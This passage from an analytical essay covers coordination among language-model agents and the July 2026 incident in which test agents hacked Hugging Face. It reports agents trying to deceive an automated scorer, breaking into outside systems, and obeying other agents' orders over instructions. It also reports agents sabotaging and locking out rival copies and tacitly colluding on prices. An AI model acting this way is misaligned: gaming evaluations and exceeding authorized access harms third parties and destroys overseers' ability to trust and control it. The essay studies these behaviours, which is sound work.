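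Under Riedl and Rosas's proposal, researchers would have to specify what they are claiming. They would report their choice of parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure, and try a second redundancy measure that could disagree with the first. Riedl and Rosas also recommend testing the whole method on cases with known answers, such as exclusive-or. These are good rules, but Riedl's original experiment does not fully meet them, since its two redundancy measures give the same false synergy for unconnected coins.

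Riedl and Rosas call the criterion falsifiable, but there are at least 19 competing approaches, and a group may show synergy under one definition but not another. They reply that many definitions agree in practice and that researchers should choose one to suit the problem. They also accept simpler measures, and value the decomposition partly because it provides a vocabulary for explaining what those measures capture. On that reading, the proposal is easier to defend but no longer settles whether a particular group is emergent.

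In their own summary, they cite the guessing game as evidence that prompting agents to think about others shifts groups towards "synergy dominance". But in the original results, that condition had the fewest groups with significant pair synergy and showed no triplet gain.

Riedl and Rosas regard causal abstraction as a complement to information measures, because it identifies variables that describe a whole system but does not separate synergy from redundancy. Measuring synergy has a limitation that matters more for group agency. It can show that members' actions fit together in a way no single member's actions reveal, but not that the group would adapt to reach a goal if circumstances changed.

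### Synergy without a shared intention

The two coins and the lamp have perfect synergy but no intentions. Two robots that have agreed to push a table in the same rhythm may have a joint intention even though their movements are entirely redundant. Riedl likewise treats synergy as a structural property and warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from it.

An experiment on intention would have to change what the agents believe about one another. In the guessing game, an experimenter could wait until the sum is slightly too low and then tell one agent that the other nine are about to raise their guesses. An agent that adjusts to what it expects the others to do should hold its guess or lower it, while one that responds only to the feedback will raise it.

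## Experiments on how language-model agents coordinate

Most experiments on how language-model agents coordinate, including Riedl's guessing game, use copies of one language model. Agreement among the copies is hard to interpret because models with the same training may make similar choices without sharing a goal, or even without any contact.

### Copies that choose alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of Claude agents making the same choice. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

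Agents in separate runs can't influence one another, so any agreement between them must come from the model and the prompt. Experimenters can measure this agreement as a baseline by counting how often copies in separate runs make the same choice. Only agreement above the baseline can come from interaction, and interaction can produce agreement even when the agents don't share a goal.

Agents can also do damage by making the same choices. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their own rewards. So copies that reason alike do not automatically reason as a team. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from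 Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which discusses the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, warns that misaligned behaviour might also appear in many copies at once.

The multiple-choice questions that Aharon and colleagues used also show how much players gain from trying to match. The table compares scores when players were told only to pick an option and when they were told to match a partner. Random choice would give a score of 1, and the highest possible score on a question with five options is 5.

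| | Amsterdam: pick | Amsterdam: match | Nottingham: pick | Nottingham: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Trying to match raised people's scores by 0.73 and 0.98, but raised the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. On one question, about which prize to win, people's score rose from 1.46 to 4.33 because nearly everyone who was trying to match chose money, while the models' score fell slightly, from 2.80 to 2.71.

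### Conventions that nobody asked for

Agents can also come to agree through repeated interaction. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five interactions, but the prompt never mentioned a wider population. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models.

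At first the agents rarely matched, but within about 15 rounds they were all using the same letter, though Llama 2 agents took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement, at about the same speed. Different runs settled on different letters, so the copies were not simply picking the same favourite. Each agent had a reason to match its current partner, but none had the goal of getting everyone to use the same letter.

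Some letters won more often than others even when individual agents had no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama 3.1 with the letters Q and M. Agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. But an agent that failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, next chose M 85% of the time. An agent that failed twice in the reverse order, first playing Q and then M, next chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents overall chose M 56% of the time, and each success with M made later agents more likely to repeat it.

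*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended this to eleven pairs of words and four models. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same slight leanings between "her" and "his", yet populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". As populations grew, chance mattered less, until the same word won every time. This took two agents in one case and around 10,000 in another. To study populations that large, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, and used those probabilities to simulate agents. In smaller groups, the simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

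Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding scripted agents that always used the other letter. The share of scripted agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment with people. Llama 3.1 populations that started by agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it even without scripted agents. The agents evidently used whichever letter seemed likely to match their next partner's and were not committed to the convention as a group.

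### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the reward for matching other agents. Half the agents in a group started with one arbitrary opinion and half with another, usually the letters k and z. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose which to support. The prompt described the others as the agent's "friends" but included no instruction to agree with them. Agents had no memory, and the researchers randomly swapped the letters during a run so that a preference for one letter could not produce a consensus.

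In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. A simple rule describes the difference. Let m be the number of agents supporting the first opinion, minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. The probability that the next agent supports the first opinion is

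P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*. If β is 0, agents choose at random. The agents in the spin-glass simulations followed an equivalent formula.

Suppose 60 of 100 agents support the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent supports it with probability 69%. If every agent chose again with that probability, m would rise to about 0.38. If β is 0.5, the probability is 55%, and m would fall to about 0.10. A small majority therefore tends to grow if β is above 1 and to vanish if β is below 1.

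Full agreement requires a stronger force in a larger group. In a group that already agrees, an agent choosing again dissents with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2β)), which is roughly exp(−2β). In each round of N choices, about N × exp(−2β) agents dissent. This number falls to one when

β = ½ ln N,

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive for reaching full agreement quickly. With 1,000 agents the threshold is about 3.5. If β were 2, about 18 of the 1,000 would dissent in the next round. For most models, β also gets weaker as the group grows, so there is a size beyond which full agreement becomes extremely unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested.

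The rule fitted all ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities. The evidence is most limited for the largest groups, because the coordination time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. The published version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, compares these group sizes with those of informal human groups. However, Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that people hold groups together through relationships and shared goals, while these agents only read a list of choices.

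Following the majority can also lead a group away from what its members would choose alone. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies by the same team and others. In one, models that answered simple visual questions perfectly when alone gave wrong answers once told that a group had chosen those answers. In the other, groups of 50 agents got stuck on positions that their members individually opposed. A few planted agents could move a group to such a position, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed the planted agents. If the agents had a joint goal of getting the answer right, that goal influenced them less than the majority did.

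### Whether teams beat single agents

Agreement on an arbitrary letter doesn't show that a group can get work done. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so a team could not outperform a single agent just by using more computation. In some teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. In others, they reported to a lead agent, talked directly to one another, or did both.

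Teams with a lead agent did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent less for reasoning, and each has to work from other agents' summaries instead of the full record. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold for teams with a lead agent, which could catch mistakes before combining the results.

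Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of further configurations on two software benchmarks. It presents the threshold as a practical rule rather than a universal law, which seems right because the full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. If the rule holds, teams will become less useful on existing tasks as models improve. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* likewise describes developers who spent months building elaborate teams, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked just as well.

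Anthropic gave the team more freedom in its own test, asking 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its flaws lay outside the code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within that code, the two methods performed about equally well per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups. The agents in the team built their own tools and came to specialise in different types of flaw, which independent copies with identical prompts would have had less reason to do.

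### When each member holds part of the evidence

A team has its clearest advantage when its members know different things. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on 65 tasks of this kind in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to West City and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. One agent alone knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another alone knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge. Two more private facts rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill.

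Groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The agents often agreed on what everyone knew before anyone mentioned the private facts. People make the same mistake. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups discussed shared information much more than information that only one member had.

Li and colleagues then changed the discussion to find out where it went wrong. The table gives the share of correct choices on 18 of the tasks.

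| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two key facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they failed to volunteer them or ask for them. An agent with a joint goal has a reason to tell its partners what they don't know. Nobody had told these agents that their information differed, though, so their failure doesn't by itself show that they lacked such a goal. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1, telling the agents about the difference raised accuracy only to 36.7%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Some of the failure therefore comes from how the agents act on a goal rather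 than from whether they have one.

Larger groups gained less from discussion. Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven. The researchers gave groups of different sizes different tasks, so harder tasks may explain some of the difference.

Newer models can do much better. In Anthropic's version, groups of four chose between two options. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. The other Claude models scored between 17% and 36%, worse than chance, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option.

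### Working on shared code and setting prices

Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. It measured coordination by how many proposed code changes each group merged into the main version and how much agents worked on the same files. For example, an agent that wrote 30 lines of a 100-line file would have a sharing score of 0.7 for that file, the fraction of lines it didn't write.

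Groups of 80 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 each proposed about 900 changes but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also sharing files substantially. A high merge rate alone therefore doesn't show that agents worked well together, since they may have avoided one another. Assigning roles or making one agent the chief executive made little difference, and all the resulting games were bad.

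Agents coordinated more easily when selling goods. Anthropic had three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, set prices for the same product. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list when they had no way to send messages.

The messages are good evidence of a joint goal because the agents proposed keeping prices up together and accepted the proposal. The silent price matching is weaker evidence. Each agent might have matched the others because undercutting them would start a price war, or several copies of the same model might have worked out the same price separately. Hiding the list from one seller would help distinguish these explanations. Offering one seller a large profit for undercutting would test whether it would keep to the agreement.

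### Separating a shared goal from shared habits

An experimenter who suspects that copies are only choosing alike can change one agent's situation and watch what it does about the others.

| Change | Expected if the agent only follows its own habits | Expected if it has a joint goal |
|---|---|---|
| One member gets new information | It uses the information itself | It also tells partners who need it |
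| A different partner takes over | It carries on as before | It adjusts so that the pair can still succeed |
| The goal becomes impossible for one member | It stops, or keeps trying alone | It tells the others or helps them find another way |

Li and colleagues varied the information each agent had and found that agents often did not share important facts. Anthropic also varied agents' information, and in a separate experiment had one of four scripted sources lie to an agent that was choosing between routes. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, even when the source lied often, while accuracy with the Sonnet models fell to 62%. This experiment tests whether an agent can tell which sources to trust, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent has a shared goal, because the sources were scripts.

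Several studies varied the agents' partners. Adding scripted agents to the naming game showed that the other agents respond to the partners they meet rather than following fixed habits. But each agent earned points for matching, so self-interest is enough to explain why it adapted. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to dissent, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49% but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%, so the Gemini agents had apparently relied on cooperative partners. When Aharon and colleagues pooled people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the matching score on the Nottingham questions fell 0.87 below that of people alone. It was still 0.49 below when the prompt stated that the partner was a person from Nottingham, so the model adjusted only partly to its partner.

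None of these experiments gave agents a shared goal and then told only one of them that the goal had become impossible. The nearest is Anthropic's experiment with incompatible goals. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out, and disguised their own work as a rival's. Over 120 runs per model, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, but in most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or did not end.

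In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a speed contest between the languages. The agent assigned Rust noted privately that Rust would probably win, so proposing the contest served its own goal. The losing agents' behaviour is more informative, because they gave up their users' instructions and accepted the result, as a joint commitment to the contest would require. However, a general tendency to defer to fair procedures would lead them to do the same. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by having the winner secretly break the agreed rules and revealing this to only one of the losers. An agent bound by a joint commitment should then tell the other loser and challenge the winner, instead of quietly restarting its own version.

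## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as collective action

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, and OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents came to work together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

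### From a request for help to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to break in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

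OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some that got stuck noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

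The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found it. They therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. On 11 July hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 eventually joined the attack, but none of this work improved their scores.

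### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the board's activity in that week. The investigation did not cover agents' use of improvised boards during training in May and June, or the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems by some agents after 13 July.

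Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the rest ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not question. They caught their AI analysts in several errors and warn that these may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. OpenAI removed some figures and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased much of the rest.

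The message counts are more reliable than the claims about motives, because an agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its action. A single well-documented episode shows that something happened, but not that it was typical.

### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and much more computing time. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over. The successor chose to delegate and handed out hundreds of assignments. It sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

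Other agents took on more specialised roles. An owner was responsible for a project or a shared resource, and a recruiter looked for volunteers. During the attack, coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes". Agents posted HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to end an activity.

Similar agents invented one of these conventions, the mailbox, independently, and then others copied it. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list had become too crowded, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. About eight hours after that, an agent inspected a newly created mailbox, noted the "new convention" and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

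Some agents also risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could crash their runs. Early on, one volunteer announced a risky test and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

### Conflict, duplication and refusal

The coordination often failed. The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts". One agent found that somebody had overwritten its team's files despite its HOLD, and another group protested that an agent was blocking its queue and ignoring requests to pause. An agent with a high-stakes proposal gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead when nobody replied.

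Some agents refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the break-in "clearly unethical". But refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

The group may also have depended on a few leaders. The eleven most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But many other agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside the group ended their runs, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. The drop therefore can't show how much the group needed its coordinators. The founder's handover suggests that the group could replace a coordinator if it had time.

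### Joint goal

The agents with impossible tasks all wanted a general way to make the scorer pass them, so their goals were similar but not necessarily joint. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when it gained the most new participants. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

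| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The figure of 97 fits either interpretation, since information about the scorer would have helped the agent that found it as well as everyone else. The volunteers' actions are more informative. One agent set up an experiment whose result only others could use, because it would appear after that agent's own run had ended. The agent reasoned that the experiment would help its peers, although it would never see the result itself.

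There is also some evidence of the duty to report failure, which Levesque and colleagues make part of a joint goal. On 13 July, after Hugging Face locked the agents out, one agent found that a credential had stopped working, reasoned that it should still tell the others, and posted that this route no longer worked. Another agent that lost its access decided to wait. A joint goal is therefore plausible for the agents that worked on the long shared projects, but there is no good evidence that all 700 attackers had one.

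### Mutual commitment

An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run a test that would probably prevent it from completing its own task, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to put the test off for two hours. Another agent replied that the information would save hundreds and added, "please honor commit." On Gilbert's account, partners in a joint commitment have the standing to make this kind of demand. KAM1196A reluctantly concluded that it would keep its promise, citing continuity and fairness. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the test.

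KAM1196A tried to delay but then decided to keep its promise, which is some evidence of a real commitment. But it also believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, and it judged that the information was worth more to the others than its remaining budget was to itself. It could have made the same decision without feeling bound by the promise.

Most of the attackers do not seem to have promised anything. Many took an open place in a project after little deliberation, and the investigators describe no message in which the whole group committed itself to the attack. Any joint commitments were probably between pairs of agents or within small teams.

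Some apparent commitment may also have been deference. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. An agent it didn't know then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although it had never agreed to follow the other agent's orders.

Training may explain part of this. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes they carried the habit over to settings without the tool. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of parts of the incident, found that agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. It presents this only as possible crude evidence about training. That caution is reasonable, because the instructions described the agents' training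 without changing it.

### Meshing plans

The best example of meshing plans comes from a small team with a shared file that only one member, B, was allowed to change. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file only after nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D, said it would hold off on making changes itself, and went back to monitoring.

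This is close to Bratman's condition that partners intend to act through sub-plans that mesh. D treated B's role as a limit on its own plan even while B was absent, and each adjusted to what the other had done. In another case, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner and asked the board to consent or veto. A second agent vetoed the email on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea.

Failures elsewhere do not rule out such intentions, because an agent that posts a HOLD is trying to make plans fit together even if another agent ignores it. The agent that ignores the HOLD may not have that intention. Giving the others 40 seconds to object looks like consultation but leaves them no real opportunity to adjust. Message counts suggest that explicit coordination was a small part of the traffic. For 7 to 13 July, the investigators counted about 3,800 coordination messages, such as holds,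 claims and vetoes, compared with about 37,400 that shared information or ideas and 19,300 questions or requests. Agents may have adjusted their plans in response to any of these, so the counts do not measure how well the plans meshed.

### Common knowledge

All the agents on the board could read the same messages, but reading one did not tell an agent who else had read it. There were also so many entries that no agent could assume the others had noticed any particular one. Even the founder mistakenly thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when its own message had inspired them.

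A reply could show that a particular agent had read a message but, as in the coordinated attack problem, replies could not create full common knowledge. The agents also could not always be sure who had written a message. On 13 July, after cases of mistaken identity, 19 of them began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could verify the sender. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

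It probably helped that the agents were copies of one model. The founder's first message was so terse that an outsider could hardly have understood it, but other agents understood such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared implicit context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

A shared background can also spread mistakes. The agents could not have had common knowledge that the scorer would check their methods, because it did not check them. At most, they had a false mutual belief that it would. *The Crowd in the Machine* makes the related point that a collective may coordinate well while its beliefs are wrong, and that neither good coordination nor accurate beliefs would make its actions authorised.

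The agents may not have needed full common knowledge to form a joint intention. A small team that posted its plans and answered questions could meet Bratman's weaker requirement of openness, though a newcomer among hundreds of attackers probably could not.

### Group agency

The group had rough counterparts of List's three conditions for agency. The board stored what its members had learned, projects continued after the agents that started them had gone, and members acted on what they read. On 11 July, after an agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A single agent that had found a better way to reach its goal would shift its effort in much the same way, but so would hundreds of separate agents that each wanted a passing score and read the same news.

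An experimenter could apply the causal test of Jørgensen and colleagues by telling half the members that they had already passed, though nobody ran such a test during the incident. Those members should keep working for the others if the group is acting as one agent to defeat the scorer for everybody, and leave if each member cares only about its own score.

The case for a group agent is also weak on Pettit's account, because the group had no reliable way to keep its judgements consistent. It had no agreed rule for deciding which HOLD took priority or whose plan counted as the group's. Some agents looked to the board for authority, but any agent that answered could speak for it.

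### A board with authority but no mind of its own

*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) uses "the Board" to mean the social order that the agents created, not the place where they left messages. Grinbaum finds "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation" in the Board. Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous and it had no unified procedure for making decisions. Yet agents created conventions and commitments that they and later arrivals treated as reasons to act, as KAM1196A did when it hesitated over its promise.

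Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which exist only through what individuals do but still constrain them. The comparison explains how the group could have authority over its members without being an agent, just as a queue constrains people without having a goal. On this view, leadership is a function that passes from one agent to another, so the successor was never the group's sovereign. Grinbaum also warns that press accounts of a "swarm" or "hive mind" present many agents with different reasons as one protagonist.

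This reading fits the lack of a decision procedure better than full group agency does. Its claim about authority is less well supported because it relies heavily on striking episodes that AI analysts picked out, and Grinbaum accepts that nobody knows how representative those episodes are.

### A tribe instead of a swarm

Morris (2026) argues in the *Fortune* article *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents worked as a tribe. Members of a swarm respond to their neighbours, as birds do in a flock, whereas members of a tribe share a culture. Morris thinks human ancestors built this culture in stages. They first copied their peers, which created norms, then emulated admired members, which created ideals such as sacrifice for the group, and finally maintained institutions that sustained the community over time.

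There is evidence for each element. Agents copied the mailbox, volunteered for risky tests and set up a way to prove their identities. Morris also thinks the agents went through the same steps as human evolution, but the timing does not support this well. The founder handed over its notes on the morning of 9 July, and the first volunteers took risks for others that morning. The first mailbox appeared only that evening, and agents began copying the idea the next day. Grinbaum offers the simpler explanation that the models had already learned words such as "team", "veto" and "sacrifice" from human writing, so they could use the whole repertoire at once.

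The contrast with a swarm is also overstated. The agents had shared rules and roles, which a flock of birds lacks, but hundreds of them joined the attack within hours of seeing others succeed. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing the same. This spread resembles the local contagion that Morris attributes to swarms.

### Many agents after their own scores

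The agents may also have cooperated because each wanted to pass its own test. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it did, and applies the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that people find other means when a goal is heavily emphasised and the legitimate means are blocked. The agents had a score to achieve and no legitimate way to achieve it, so neither a group mind nor a joint commitment is needed to explain why they looked for another way.

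*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) supports the first step of this explanation. In its simulated version of the incident, half of the agents could not finish their tasks. A single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating through it, and those that were stuck asked for help. This shows how cooperation can begin but does not explain why some agents later gave up their own chances. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that finding the shared board does not explain how the agents first converged on it, because several explanations fit the observation.

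Accounts of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face also differ in emphasis. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The investigators roughly classified the 100 joiners by aim: about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Either aim could help an agent raise its own score.

Self-interest is a weaker explanation for why the agents shared so freely. An agent that cared only about its own score would do best to let others take the risks and then read their results. Wijk and colleagues did not notice such free-riding, and they found that explicit trades of favours were rare. However, an agent lost little by sharing a discovery, and many of the volunteers had little budget left or believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did.

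One agent's behaviour fits the self-interested reading particularly well. It had proposed a kind of experiment that would help the others but could interfere with the scoring of its own task. Several agents with little time left tried it. When its own turn came, the agent estimated that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit and removed its experiment minutes before submitting. Another agent, which had a very large budget, agreed to a sacrifice under pressure, but only after reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to nothing.

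The transcripts might help to separate these readings. If agents that thought they could still pass almost never volunteered, concern for their own scores would explain most of the apparent sacrifice. If they volunteered nearly as often as agents that had given up on passing, that explanation would be wrong. Wijk and colleagues do not report this comparison.

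## Dividing responsibility among agents in a group

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and almost any one of them could have been absent without stopping it. If agents are responsible only for what would not have happened without them, hardly any of the 700 were responsible. For cases like this, researchers who study causation have developed measures that assign degrees of responsibility.

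### Degrees of causal responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone. But if five of them had voted the other way, each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. An agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that agent. In the 11–0 vote N is 5, so each voter bears 1/6. In a 6–5 vote N is 0, so each majority voter bears 1, and the losing voters bear none.

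These numbers add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the landslide, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. The same would hold for ten agents that each try a different password, knowing that exactly one will open a private database.

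Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of both measures. They regard Truman as partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but say that a moral judgement would also have to consider what else he could have done.

### Blame, cost and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the alternatives. They compare what an agent did with each other action it could have taken:

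blameworthiness = δ × (K − extra cost) / K.

Here δ is how much the alternative would have reduced the probability of the bad outcome, and the extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent. K must exceed the cost of every action, and a larger K reduces the effect of cost on blameworthiness. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative. Suppose an agent could have cut the chance of a data leak from 90% to 20% by running checks at an extra cost of 30, and K is 100. Its blameworthiness is (0.9 − 0.2) × (100 − 30)/100 = 0.49.

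The probabilities need not be the agent's own. A doctor who never read a drug's warning leaflet may sincerely believe the drug is safe, but we would judge the doctor by what the leaflet said. Similarly, an investigator could judge a language-model agent by the contents of a file it should have opened.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately. Like Ward and colleagues, they ask whether the agent would still have acted if its action could not affect the outcome. They also distinguish intending to affect an outcome from intending a particular result. For example, a surgeon who performs a risky operation on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death.

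The formula gives odd results for groups. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too. Nobody could have made much difference alone, so the formula assigns each fisherman a blameworthiness near zero, although together they could have saved the fish.

### Dividing a group's blame

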